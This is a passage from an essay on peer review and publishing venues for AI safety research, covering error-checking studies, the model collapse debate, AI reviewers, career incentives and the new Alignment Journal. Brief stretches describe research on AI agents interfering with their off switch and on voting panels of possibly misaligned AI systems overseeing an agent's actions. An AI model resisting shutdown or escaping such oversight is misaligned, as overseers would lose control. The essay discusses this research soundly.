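Machine learning papers also contain many errors after review. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that contradicted a table. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor. In one of the worse cases, a paper said a dataset had 30 million phrase pairs when it had about 300,000.

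Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. They also planted 90 errors in papers they had written, and the checker found 60% of them. The checker therefore misses errors more often than it raises false alarms.

TMLR gives more weight to correctness than the conferences do, but its papers were no more accurate. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake, one that might affect the results or mislead a typical reader, in 36% of TMLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers. The comparison is a little unfair to TMLR because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018, and mistakes have become more common since. In 2025 papers, the checker flagged an average of 5.5 mistakes per paper at TMLR, 5.9 at NeurIPS and 5.2 at ICLR. TMLR also has no page limit, and longer papers have more room for mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues did not check the papers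 as first submitted, so it is unknown how many errors reviewers had already removed.

Wrong formulas matter as much in safety papers as in any others, but the most damaging mistakes in safety experiments often concern what a test measures. For example, researchers may count a false answer as deception when the model was only confused. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design, so their figures exclude such mistakes. The errors in the *BMJ* trial are more similar, but medical reviewers can compare a paper with long-established checklists for reporting trials, while researchers who test language models for dangerous behaviour have no standards as settled.

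### What changes between preprint and publication

In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared 184 biomedical preprints from the first months of COVID-19 with the versions that journals later published, to see whether review changes a paper's claims. A main conclusion in the abstract changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. Over half of the abstracts had changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion. Roughly a quarter of the papers gained or lost significant content in their figures.

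Papers also become a little more complete. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, used a checklist of details that a biomedical paper should report, such as the statistical tests and the source of the materials. The published versions included 4.7 percentage points more of these details than the same papers' preprints. The improvement was no larger at journals with a higher impact factor. The scorers could usually tell which version they were reading, which may have influenced their scores.

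Other comparisons found larger changes in studies that doctors might act on quickly. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* found that 24% of the 139 studies with more than one version changed the conclusion in the abstract. Some of these changes came between two preprints, before journal publication. *An evaluation of the preprints*, on the 2022 mpox outbreak, found three changes that reversed a study's conclusion, but rated the overall quality of preprints and published papers about the same.

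None of these studies can separate changes prompted by referees from changes the authors would have made anyway. They also leave out preprints that no journal published, which may include the worst ones. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) offers some evidence that reviewers do cause changes. It reports that authors tended to revise accepted papers more when the first scores were middling or low.

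A longer revision may not improve the research, though. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports interviews with authors whose papers ICLR had rejected after reviewers raised ethical concerns. One described adding tables and metrics to a "mostly similar" paper before resubmitting it. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged.

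The safety papers described earlier also changed little. Thornley softened one verb in an abstract, and Alfonseca and colleagues kept their title.

### Why safety papers are harder to referee

A company can change or withdraw a language model while a journal is reviewing a safety paper about it, whereas a drug stays the same while a journal reviews a trial of it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many researchers had used in experiments. It kept access open for researchers after they complained. If a referee asks for another test after a model is gone, the authors have to repeat everything on a newer model or leave the question open.

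Many of the most important models are also closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot see their internal workings or training data. Referees seldom rerun experiments in any field, but in most fields other laboratories can do so later, and authors know it. When a company reports what it found inside its own unreleased model, nobody outside can repeat the work. Referees can ask the company for more detail, as they did with DeepSeek, but they must take the answer largely on trust.

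Researchers also disagree about basic terms. Some would call a false statement deception if the model's own reasoning contradicts it, while others would require evidence that the model intended to mislead. A referee from the second group may therefore consider a claim of deception exaggerated when a referee from the first considers it accurate. The dispute over "emergent" at *Nature* was also about terminology, and it took up space in the reviews that could have gone to the experiments.

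Editors have difficulty finding expert reviewers who have no stake in the result. The people who know most about training large models work for the companies that sell them, so an editor with a paper from OpenAI may have to choose between former OpenAI employees and employees of its competitors. Academics may depend on a company for funding or free access to its models, or hope to work there. An editor can ask reviewers to declare such interests, but excluding everyone who has one may leave few specialists.

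Authors sometimes leave out details that would be dangerous to publish. A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may publish the score but not the questions, so a referee cannot judge whether the questions were realistic or whether the answers were already in a textbook. A journal with confidential review could let referees read the missing material privately. This would be harder at TMLR, which makes manuscripts public during review.

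### The dispute over model collapse

A *Nature* paper shows how a finding can pass review and still mislead people about its importance. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) considered what would happen as AI-written text filled the web and companies trained new models on it, a question more about the reliability of future AI systems than about their goals. They claimed that indiscriminate training on such text causes "irreversible defects" and that models gradually lose information about the rarer parts of the original data. They called this model collapse.

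Suppose one in every thousand sentences mentions a certain rare bird, and a model learns from 1,000 randomly chosen sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If that happens, the model cannot mention the bird in the text used to train the next model. Each generation loses a few more rare things this way, and nothing brings them back. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if every generation learns only from the one before it, the variety in the data eventually shrinks to nothing.

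The experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The first model was trained further on Wikipedia articles and then generated an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model was trained on that dataset, and so on. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34, where lower perplexity means better text prediction. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

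Journalists preferred the more dramatic result. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, a summary for the press, described models that repeated phrases. It also described a test that began with text about medieval architecture, in which the model was producing a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

Rylan Schaeffer, a machine learning researcher, objected in *Comments on Shumailov et al* that the experiment did not resemble what companies do. Shumailov and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and replaced the old data in each generation, whereas companies keep their old data and add to it. Meta, for example, trained successive generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). When Schaeffer and others added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it, their models did not collapse.

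Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, then argued that researchers had been using eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Suppose a model forgets some rare facts over several generations, and its overall error rises a little and then levels off. The model has collapsed if collapse means losing part of the original data, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

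Some researchers still defend a version of the original claim. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to definitions based on the average result of many training runs, because a company can afford only one. Under its definition, a single chain of models collapses if, after enough generations, the final model is almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, even when each generation has a very large amount of data.

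By 2026 the discussion had moved on to the conditions under which models collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In this theory, a model collapses if unstable data from models with no stable source of their own can reach it, directly or through other models. A model trained entirely on AI-written text can avoid collapse if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

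The theorem in Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", still holds for models that learn only from their predecessors. The paper's broader warning about AI-written text has held up much less well, since leading models have kept improving as such text has spread across the web. The paper's own result with 10% real data had already pointed in this direction, but the title makes it easy to miss.

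*Nature* took almost seven months to accept "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data". Its referees could have checked the proof and the experiment, but the main problem was judging whether the set-up resembled the way companies train models, which companies mostly keep secret. A referee with no inside knowledge could still have asked Shumailov and colleagues to present one doubtful claim as a prediction. They wrote that they could "easily replicate" all the experiments with larger models trained from scratch, but had decided not to because of the carbon emissions.

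### AI as a reviewer

Conferences have begun to use AI to help with reviewing, and have tested it on a much larger scale than journals have. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read each ICLR 2025 review and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. Most suggestions were to make vague criticisms specific. If a reviewer wrote that the experiments were unconvincing, the system might suggest naming a better test.

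Before reviewing started, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which the system could comment on all, half or none of a paper's reviews. It sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents each. Reviewers who got feedback revised 26.6% of their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases where the reviewer had followed most of the suggestions.

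The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the papers ended up with fewer errors. Their system rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because it had to quote a passage as proof.

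For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in several stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and included no score, and every paper still had human reviewers.

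In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and gave too much weight to minor issues. About 49% of the reviewers and chairs said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Opinions from people who chose to answer are weaker evidence than a count of planted errors. OpenAI, whose models AAAI used, donated the computing credits.

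Many reviewers already use AI without being asked. Detection software classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, according to labels used in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). ICLR told reviewers that it could reject their own papers if they posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. ICML let authors choose reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. It put watermarks in its PDFs to catch reviewers who broke the agreement, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

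One of Baumann and colleagues' two reasons for opposing AI-written reviews is that the reviews are too alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in ICLR's reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. An editor who asks for three reviews wants the reviewers to notice different things, but three copies of the same model may notice the same ones.

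Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers with their AI reviews and told it to rewrite the papers. The rewritten versions had no new results but scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers. GPT-5.1 and Claude also gave higher average scores (7.3 and 6.1) than human reviewers did (4.3).

Human scores at ICLR also predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this comparison is less convincing. Area chairs base their decisions partly on the human scores, and ICLR had warned them about reviews that looked fully AI-generated.

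In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Hullman thinks it is a mistake to wait for a system that nobody can manipulate, because authors will adapt to any automatic rule that affects which papers get attention. Hullman instead separates integrity checks from judgements of quality. Integrity checks cover problems such as plagiarism, invented references and missing code. Failing them is a clear problem, though a paper that passes is not necessarily good. Judgements of quality consider features such as whether a study was preregistered and whether its result is statistically significant and survives changes to the analysis. Hullman argues that researchers have not established that these features reliably identify good science. If a venue rewards them anyway, authors will put their effort into them and neglect theory and exploratory work.

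Software can check a safety paper's references and arithmetic as easily as any other paper's. But a rule favouring results repeated on many models would disadvantage first reports of a new danger in one model, and most work on closed models. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so they could not have preregistered it.

The evidence on errors also favours using AI for the narrower task. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of planted errors, while a single *BMJ* reviewer found about 30%. The errors were too different for a fair comparison, but fatigue doesn't affect the checker, it costs very little to run, and newer models are more capable than GPT-5. Editors would still need to choose the model carefully, because few authors would want a company's model used to judge a paper that criticises that company's safety record.

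### The case for abolishing review before publication

A reader of Hullman's post wanted to abolish review before publication and let researchers sort out the good papers afterwards, citing the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, who argued for this in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021). Heesen and Bright judged prepublication review by its consequences for knowledge, paying particular attention to how abolition would change scientists' incentives. They found that, of the effects they could assess with reasonable confidence, some were positive and the rest neutral, and concluded that on present evidence abolition would be at least as good as the current system in every respect.

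Defenders of review can point to the same experiments that critics use. Beygelzimer and colleagues considered whether NeurIPS should stop accepting and rejecting papers, given how much depends on luck, but still saw value in peer review. Brierley and colleagues thought preprints mostly trustworthy, but took the conclusions that changed before publication as evidence that further work on a manuscript, including review, is worthwhile. Cortes and Lawrence report that reviewers also seem to recognise weak papers. In a survey of 11,800 researchers cited by Thakkar and colleagues, 98% considered peer review essential, although only 55% were satisfied with the reviews they received.

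These benefits are modest, and the survey shows that researchers value review but not that it works. But abolishing review would also help AI safety less than it would help a field without preprints. Safety researchers already read new work months before a journal accepts it, so review delays the official version much more than it delays access to the findings. Abolition would mainly free reviewers' time, which they could spend criticising published papers if they had an incentive to.

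The model collapse paper attracted critics within days because it was in *Nature* and was widely known in the field. Most safety papers never get that much attention, and a journal's two or three reviewers may be the only outsiders who ever read them closely.

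## Do safety researchers need journal papers for their careers?

Some researchers need journal articles to get or keep a job, whether or not journal review improves their papers. Most philosophers and economists do. Computer scientists can usually manage with conference papers, and people at AI laboratories often need neither.

### Laboratories, nonprofits and fellowships

Anthropic's careers page has encouraged applicants to put independent research, blog posts and open-source software at the top of their résumés. Other laboratories more often ask for a publication record when advertising for research scientists, but they usually name the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

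Fellowships also tend to look at the work itself. At MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, mentors choose participants largely through written answers, test tasks and interviews. A paper helps an applicant mainly by showing that they can finish a project, and a good preprint with code shows this nearly as well. Safety nonprofits hire from the same small field, where people often already know a candidate's preprints.

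Visas are a partial exception. Researchers applying for a US O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability, can use scholarly articles as evidence of that ability. Immigration officials accept papers from recognised conferences as well as journals, so the visa is a reason to publish formally but not to prefer journals.

Having no journal papers becomes a problem when a researcher wants to leave a laboratory for a university. Someone who has spent five years writing reports for the laboratory's website may have done excellent work but have few publications that a university committee knows how to evaluate.

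### Computer science departments

The Computing Research Association tells North American departments to treat conference papers as equal or preferable to journal articles. CSRankings, a popular ranking of departments, counts papers at selected conferences but has not counted those in JMLR or TMLR, so a professor's ten TMLR papers would not improve the department's rank.

A hiring committee that reads the papers and reference letters can decide for itself how much weight to give TMLR. But a new PhD competing for a post in machine learning is probably safer with some papers at the big conferences, because busy committee members recognise those conferences at once.

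### Philosophy, law and the social sciences

Philosophers usually present only drafts at conferences, so a philosophy hiring committee may not realise that a NeurIPS paper is a finished, refereed publication. Candidates have to explain this in their applications, and some readers will still discount the paper.

Economics departments are stricter. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan found that articles in five journals strongly predict who gets tenure at leading American departments. None of the five specialises in AI, so a young economist who spends two years on a safety paper for NeurIPS takes a considerable career risk.

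American law professors publish mainly in student-edited law reviews, which usually don't use outside referees. Authors can submit to many reviews at once, so an article on liability for AI accidents may be accepted quickly, but it may be published without anyone who understands language models checking it.

Political scientists need journal articles and, in many departments, a book. Psychologists need articles, and safety research suits them better than most because experiments on how people respond to AI fit ordinary psychology journals.

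The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, offers some evidence on these habits. REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel C and Sub-panels 13 to 24* (2022) covers the social sciences, including economics, law and politics. Journal articles were the largest category of submitted work in every subject, followed by books. Universities choose what they submit, so the submissions reflect what they consider their best work rather than everything their staff wrote.

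### Why a paper may not count

Some universities count a paper only if its venue is in Scopus or Web of Science, the two main commercial citation databases. A journal's publisher or editors apply to the database, whose staff and advisers check things like whether the journal appears regularly, has a proper review process and publishes its ethics policy. If they approve the journal, the database lists its articles and counts their citations. The average number of citations per article determines the journal's rank within its subject.

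University rules can refer to any of these steps. One university might require two articles in Scopus for promotion, while another requires one in a journal ranked in the top quarter of its field. An administrator can check either requirement without reading the articles. But a new journal has no listing at first, however good its reviewing is, and even once listed, it has no rank until it has enough citations.

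TMLR opened in 2022, and dblp, a free bibliography of computer science, began to list it in 2023, but technical faults kept dblp from listing its papers properly until some time in 2024. Cho and colleagues report that several authors asked the editors to try to get TMLR indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, because its papers otherwise did not count at some institutions. The editors recalled that these included universities in South America and Europe.

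TMLR applied to Scopus and Web of Science in mid-2024. Scopus approved it on 14 January 2025, and the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of free-to-read journals, added it a day later. Web of Science had not yet announced a decision. Authors whose universities insist on Web of Science should look TMLR up in its free Master Journal List before submitting. Authors with older TMLR papers should also check that Scopus lists the paper itself, since databases do not always go back to a journal's first issue.

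Computer scientists have long found these databases too narrow. For the UK's 2014 research assessment, the computing panel planned to use citation counts from both Scopus and Google Scholar, which covers far more conferences and preprints. REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11* page records that the organisers and Google Scholar could not agree on a way to supply the data in bulk.

### The United Kingdom: no official ranking

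The REF has no list of approved venues. Expert panels read the work universities submit and grade it for originality, significance and rigour. The next round, REF 2029, has a submission deadline in November 2028, and its results will inform the distribution of about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026).

Submitted work, which the REF calls "outputs", makes up 55% of the result. Each subject unit submits 2.5 outputs for every full-time equivalent researcher, so a philosophy department with 20 would submit 50. REF 2029 (2025) allows journal articles, conference papers, books, software, datasets and policy analyses, and promises to treat all forms equally.

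In the previous round, REF 2021, no panel could use "journal impact factors or any hierarchy of journals" (*Panel criteria and working methods*, 2019), so officially a paper gained no advantage from appearing in TMLR, NeurIPS or *Philosophical Studies*. According to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), the final criteria for 2029 have the panels for medicine and the physical sciences using citation data in different ways, one social science subject using them, and the arts and humanities not using them. Computing belongs with the physical sciences and philosophy with the humanities, so a philosopher's paper does not need to be in a citation database.

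TMLR's reviewers don't assess originality or significance, which are two of the REF's three criteria, so a university has to judge them without much help from the journal's decision. In 2021 the computing panel invited universities to submit up to 100 words of facts about an output's significance, such as whether others had applied it. A safety team could have used this statement to report that a laboratory had adopted its test. Roberts notes that for 2029 universities can add up to 300 words on an output's research and contribution where the work itself does not make these clear.

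Large collaborations do well under the REF's rules because a paper with forty authors counts as one whole output, rather than a fortieth, for every university that can properly claim it. This suits the research agendas that TMLR publishes. Papers with many authors are also becoming more common in the panel that includes computing, where 7.0% of outputs had more than 15 authors in 2021, up from 3.4% in 2014, according to REF 2021's *Overview Report by Main Panel B and Sub-panels 7 to 12* (2022).

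REF 2029 also changes how much a publication helps a new employer. A university can submit a paper only if it employed one of the main contributors when the paper first appeared or, for most work, during the two years before. It therefore cannot claim papers that a new hire published at an AI laboratory, although books and other very long projects are an exception. Earlier papers still help a candidate by showing what they can do, but the department gets REF credit only for later work. A university also cannot submit a paper that a PhD student wrote alone.

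These rules bind the panels but not the departments. Someone still has to choose those 50 outputs, and a head of department who cannot follow a paper on interpretability may judge it by the name of the journal. The NCCPE, which supports universities' work with the public, advises them not to rely on prestige, but it says only that venue does not "exclusively" show quality, and hiring committees can give venue as much weight as they like.

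### China: an influential list

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, publishes China's best-known ranking of computing journals and conferences, which sorts them into classes A, B and C. Many universities have used the list to decide promotions and even to set requirements for a PhD, although the CCF describes it as a recommendation.

The 2022 edition put NeurIPS, ICML, JMLR and *Artificial Intelligence* in class A and JAIR in class B. It omitted TMLR, which had just opened, and ICLR, even though ICLR is one of the three leading machine learning conferences. A list like this can therefore lag years behind researchers' own opinions. Anyone who depends on it should check the current edition.

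The CCF counts full conference papers but not workshop papers or posters, so a TMLR paper in the Journal-to-Conference track would probably not earn class A credit for its NeurIPS poster.

The CCF ranks computing venues, so it doesn't cover *Philosophical Studies*. For philosophy in English, Chinese universities commonly use the arts and humanities index in Web of Science, which includes the journal. If a philosopher at one of these universities published a safety paper at NeurIPS, the computing school could value it far more than their own department would.

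In 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop relying on counts of indexed papers and paying cash rewards for them. It wanted assessors to read a few representative works from each person instead, and it recognised papers at top conferences as well as in journals. This policy resembles the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment of 2012, whose signatories pledge not to judge an article by its journal's impact factor. However, reading papers takes much longer than counting them and requires assessors who understand the subject, and a department with one safety researcher may have nobody else who does.

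### Choosing a venue for one result

Suppose a philosopher on a fixed-term contract at a British university argues that a new training method should stop AI agents from interfering with their off switch, and has tested the method on some small agents. The paper is ready on 1 February 2027. The table gives rough expectations based on the acceptance rates and review times in earlier sections.

| | NeurIPS | TMLR | General philosophy journal |
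|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | September 2027, if the deadline is in May as usual | Early May 2027, at the speed of 2024 | Anything from a few weeks to most of a year |
| Acceptance rate | About 25% | About 50% | 5–10% |
| Credit in a philosophy department | Uncertain, because colleagues may not know it is refereed | Uncertain, because few philosophers know the journal | High |
| Main readers | Machine learning researchers | Machine learning researchers | Philosophers |

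TMLR is the quickest dependable choice, though the surge in submissions may have slowed it since 2024. It also closed to new papers for about a month over each of the last two year-end holidays, so a paper finished in early December may have to wait until January.

Publishing in a philosophy journal could take a long time. If each journal takes four months and has a 10% chance of accepting the paper, five attempts would last until October 2028, 20 months in total, with a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one succeeds. A strong paper has better odds, and desk rejections are faster, but the contract may still end before a journal accepts the paper.

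A preprint lets people read a paper almost immediately, and TMLR allows preprints, according to JMLR's website. The philosopher could post the paper in February, and safety researchers could use it while the referees are still reviewing it.

What the philosopher cannot do is publish the same paper in all three places, since TMLR and philosophy journals both want unpublished work.

The best plan may be to write two papers. One would give the full argument, with objections and replies, for a philosophy journal. The other would report the experiments for TMLR and summarise the argument in a paragraph, citing the first paper. Each would reach readers who can judge it, and the philosopher would have something recent to show both kinds of employer. If the two are under review at the same time, the editors of each journal should know about the other paper.

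This works only if each paper has enough material of its own. REF assessors count shared material once, and if two outputs in the same submission are not distinct enough, they treat the pair as one output and leave the other unclassified, which earns nothing. Splitting a single result across two papers would lengthen the philosopher's CV without helping the department.

If the result cannot be divided, REF 2029 lets the university submit one paper to both its philosophy and computing units, provided that the paper belongs in each. The two panels grade it separately and may disagree. Open-access rules apply either way. In its *REF 2029 condensed guidance*, the University of York tells staff to deposit journal articles and conference papers in the university's repository within three months of publication. This matters most for papers in paywalled philosophy journals, since TMLR is free to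 read.

In a policy department, the disciplinary journal would be one like *Risk Analysis* or *Global Policy*. Colleagues would recognise it, but its referees might miss a flaw in the experiments, so it would make sense to submit the experiments to TMLR first and base the policy article on the reviewed results.

The philosopher should decide what to submit first based on the job they want next. For a post in philosophy, they should start by sending the argument to a philosophy journal, because it will take the longest to publish. Someone who hopes to join an AI laboratory could post the preprint, release the code and send the experiments to TMLR, and might never need the philosophy article.

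## Does alignment need a journal of its own?

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay founded the Alignment Journal in 2026 for authors like the philosopher who has to split one result between two journals. Riedel is a physicist who earlier helped compile the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, and MacKinlay was a research scientist at Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory. They argue that some alignment research is too deep to be checked properly as a forum post and is a poor fit for a machine learning conference. In their view, conferences reward short-term gains in what models can do over long-term understanding, and traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature or the problems behind it.

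Alignment theorists do publish in other journals. *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's theorems about shutdown, *Synthese* published work on reward tampering, and JMLR published a 75-page paper by Vanessa Kosoy. But JMLR's referees could accept Kosoy's theorem without deciding whether it brings a theory of safe agents any closer, which an alignment researcher would want to know before reading the paper. The best argument for a dedicated journal is that its reviewers could judge that.

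### Why not a conference?

Machine learning researchers mostly prefer conferences, so the founders had to justify starting a journal. They wanted to publish papers as soon as they were ready, and an annual conference would make some authors wait most of a year. Conferences also recruit many reviewers from the people who submit, but the founders wanted to bring in reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Organising an event would have taken a lot of work without improving reviewing. The founders may add a conference later.

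Barak objected that journal reviewers put their reviews off when they have no shared deadline. The founders agree that deadlines motivate people but think they also make reviews sloppy. They plan to pay reviewers for speed instead, and to set periodic award deadlines to give authors a target.

The organisers of RLC, a reinforcement learning conference, made a similar choice. They had always published the conference's papers in a journal but reviewed them all at once, with one deadline a year. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced on 29 October that it would take submissions all year and publish quarterly. Under the old system, the organisers had to assign whichever reviewers were available, and those reviewers did not always know the subject. They also had to decide on every paper by the same date, even if a review was missing or the reviewers needed more time for discussion.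 Authors will still present their papers at the next RLC, whereas the Alignment Journal has no annual meeting.

### Claims that outlast a model

The Alignment Journal's editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. Correctness is TMLR's main concern too, but the Alignment Journal also requires authors to state each caveat as prominently as its seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Under this rule, a referee could have asked Shumailov and colleagues to say in the abstract of their model collapse paper that the effect was much milder with 10% real data.

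To count as insightful, a paper has to improve people's understanding of intelligent systems in some principled way, not just achieve a better benchmark score. The editors will accept a good synthesis of existing ideas.

The standard for value is much higher than TMLR's, which requires only that some readers could learn something. There must be some people in the field who would gain more from reading the paper now than from reading anything else. This reintroduces judgements of importance, on which the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed. Specialists may agree more than conference reviewers do, but they may not in a young field with rival research programmes.

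The most unusual requirement is that a paper's main claim must stay significant after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, a safety protocol with a proven guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can meet this test. Authors may use experiments to support or challenge such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts at a formal theory where the authors can explain the failure.

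*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the first submissions on the Alignment Journal's home page, considers a company that cannot check everything an AI agent does, so it asks a panel of other AI systems, any of which may be misaligned, to vote on each proposed action. Each system votes to approve an action if it prefers the action's expected result to that of a default policy.

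Say the company cares equally about cost and privacy, one reviewer cares only about cost, and another cares only about privacy. Neither reviewer shares the company's goals, but an action that both approve must be good for the company. If one vote were enough, the panel could approve a tiny saving that destroyed everyone's privacy. With two reviewers of each kind, the company could safely accept three votes out of four, because any three reviewers would include at least one of each kind.

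The paper proves a general version of this. Roughly, a panel can tolerate *k* objections if and only if, whichever *k* reviewers are removed, some weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' goals, with nonnegative weights, still matches the company's. If reviewers vote strategically, the guarantee is weaker, and rules that tolerate objections can let unsafe actions through even when every reviewer is aligned. These results don't depend on which models are on the panel.

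### What the editors turn away

The editors publish a list of common reasons for desk rejection. The table's right-hand column lists outlets that publish similar work.

| Paper the Alignment Journal rejects without review | Other outlets |
|---|---|
| Interpretability findings with no formal claim about what such findings can establish | TMLR |
| Tests of what models can do or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance | TMLR, ACL conferences |
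| Benchmarks and datasets | ACL conferences |
| Unprincipled training methods judged mainly by performance | Machine learning conferences |
| Attacks and defences that don't engage with theory | TMLR, machine learning conferences |
| Agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution | TMLR for agendas, *Artificial Intelligence* for position papers |
| Surveys without deep synthesis | *ACM Computing Surveys* |

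For now, the editors are also unlikely to review papers on governance, ethics, social effects, human-AI interaction or security engineering.

This leaves out much of AI safety. Interpretability alone made up 28% of the safety papers in the count of three big conferences, and most of those interpretability papers report findings about a particular model. *Causal Abstraction* would have qualified because it sets out what an interpretability finding can establish, but few papers do that. One reader of the founders' plans suggested that "theoretical AI safety" would describe the scope better than "alignment".

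The founders reasonably don't want to review papers that good existing venues already handle, but they may lose something by separating theory from evidence. Schlatter and colleagues' experiments on shutdown, which appeared in TMLR, are the natural test of Thornley's theorems. Submitted alone, the experiments would risk a desk rejection at the Alignment Journal as a study of what models tend to do. The editors do welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", so they will have to decide case by case whether an experiment has taught something general. Emergent misalignment would have been a hard case in February 2025, when nobody had a theory of it.

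The editors welcome decision theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims are), and one of the senior editors, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. But the founders were wary when a reader asked about very speculative philosophy. They replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. They also said they can review a subject well only if they have a good editor for it. Thornley's article would probably fit, since it has theorems. An exploratory essay whose author is still working out the question probably would not, though some alignment researchers think such essays deal with the most important problems.

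### Named reviewers and a second abstract

Under the founders' plan, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. Double-blind review would be pointless because the journal requires a public preprint with the authors' names on it. Hiding names would have been more useful in a field this small, where a reviewer may well have worked with the author or hope to. *Philosophy of AI*, by contrast, describes itself as double-blind in its *About the Journal*.

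If the editors accept a paper, they normally publish the reviewers' names. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, although the authors may make the exchange public. Naming reviewers gives them credit for good work and makes them answerable for errors they let through. But keeping them anonymous after a rejection makes rejection the safer recommendation for a nervous reviewer. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without being identified.

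Each accepted paper also gets a review summary, which the founders originally called a "reviewer abstract". One of the reviewers writes it to help people decide whether to read the paper. It covers strengths, weaknesses, caveats and earlier work, and appears beside the authors' abstract. The founders think publishing only the decision to accept wastes most of what reviewers learn. TMLR addresses this by publishing the reviews, but a reader may have to read a long discussion to learn that the authors fixed a problem during review.

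The authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract. If they object and can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal publishes nothing. An editor who has spent months on a paper won't want to lose it, and the founders expect editors to work hard on a compromise, so some criticism will probably become milder.

### What a review would pay

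Bergstrom and Gross (2025), a biologist and a statistician, write in *Will anyone review this paper?* that willing and qualified reviewers are increasingly hard to find, and that the shortage may endanger peer review.

The Alignment Journal's founders want to pay for reviews. They propose a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, which they would double for an excellent review. A reviewer would also get $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

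| Review | 20-page paper | 60-page paper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on time | $500 | $1,300 |
| Standard, one week early | $600 | $1,400 |
| Excellent, on time | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract | $1,500 | $3,100 |

These rates reward care more than speed. A reviewer who takes two extra weeks to turn a standard review of a 20-page paper into an excellent one loses $200 but gains $500.

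They also make long papers expensive, and the journal is meant for long theoretical papers. The founders accept that editors on a budget would favour short papers, and think this can be appropriate because long papers take more of a reviewer's time. They may cap the number of pages that count.

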